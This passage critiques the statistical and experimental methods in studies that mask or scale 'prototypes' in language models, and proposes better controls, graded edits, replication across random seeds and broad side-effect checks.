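Yordanov and colleagues compared their "female" prototype with one gender-neutral control. Ranking two prototypes cannot give a p-value below 50%, however much their effects differ. The paper also reports results for five target words. One way to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across all five tests is to require a p-value of 1% for each, which takes at least 99 controls. One layer does not have that many, so some would have to come from other layers, where edits may typically have larger or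 smaller effects.

The controls should also be about as active on the test sentences as the prototype of interest, because masking an inactive prototype changes little, whatever it represents. Yordanov and colleagues chose their control because it showed no clear preference for either gender, which does not ensure that it was active. The editor must also choose the prototype of interest before seeing any effects, because one of the 32 in a layer will always have the largest effect.

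The next test is a series of graded edits, which scale the prototype's contribution to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal size. The output should change steadily if the prototype has a simple role. A sudden change near zero suggests a threshold, redundancy or an unnatural state. Large boosts are less informative about a prototype's normal role. Patrawala and colleagues found that amplifying a layer's contribution beyond twice its normal size starts to weaken the next layer's correction. They suggest this may help explain why effective steering has sometimes required ten times a feature's highest normal value. An edit that works only at such strengths may work by overwhelming the correction.

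If masking a single prototype has little effect, the editor should mask it together with the prototypes whose activations are most similar to its own, and compare the effect with that of masking equally large groups of controls. Replaying the later layers' contributions from the unedited run will show whether those layers compensated for the edit.

The editor should then repeat all of this on models trained from different random starting points. The prototype will be numbered differently in each, so the editor must find it again by the same procedure before measuring effects. Finding a similar label each time is not enough. Yordanov and colleagues found a prototype for COVID in all three of their models, but disrupting it did not change the predictions in a consistent way.

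Finally, the editor should check for side effects across a wide range of text. Yordanov and colleagues measured perplexity on the same short sentences they used to test the target words. That test could easily miss the damage from masking a prototype for "women" that also helped the model handle dates or legal terms. A better test would use several thousand passages on many subjects, report the change in perplexity for each subject separately, and list the tokens whose probabilities changed most. The same measurements on the control edits would show how much disruption to expect from masking any equally active prototype.
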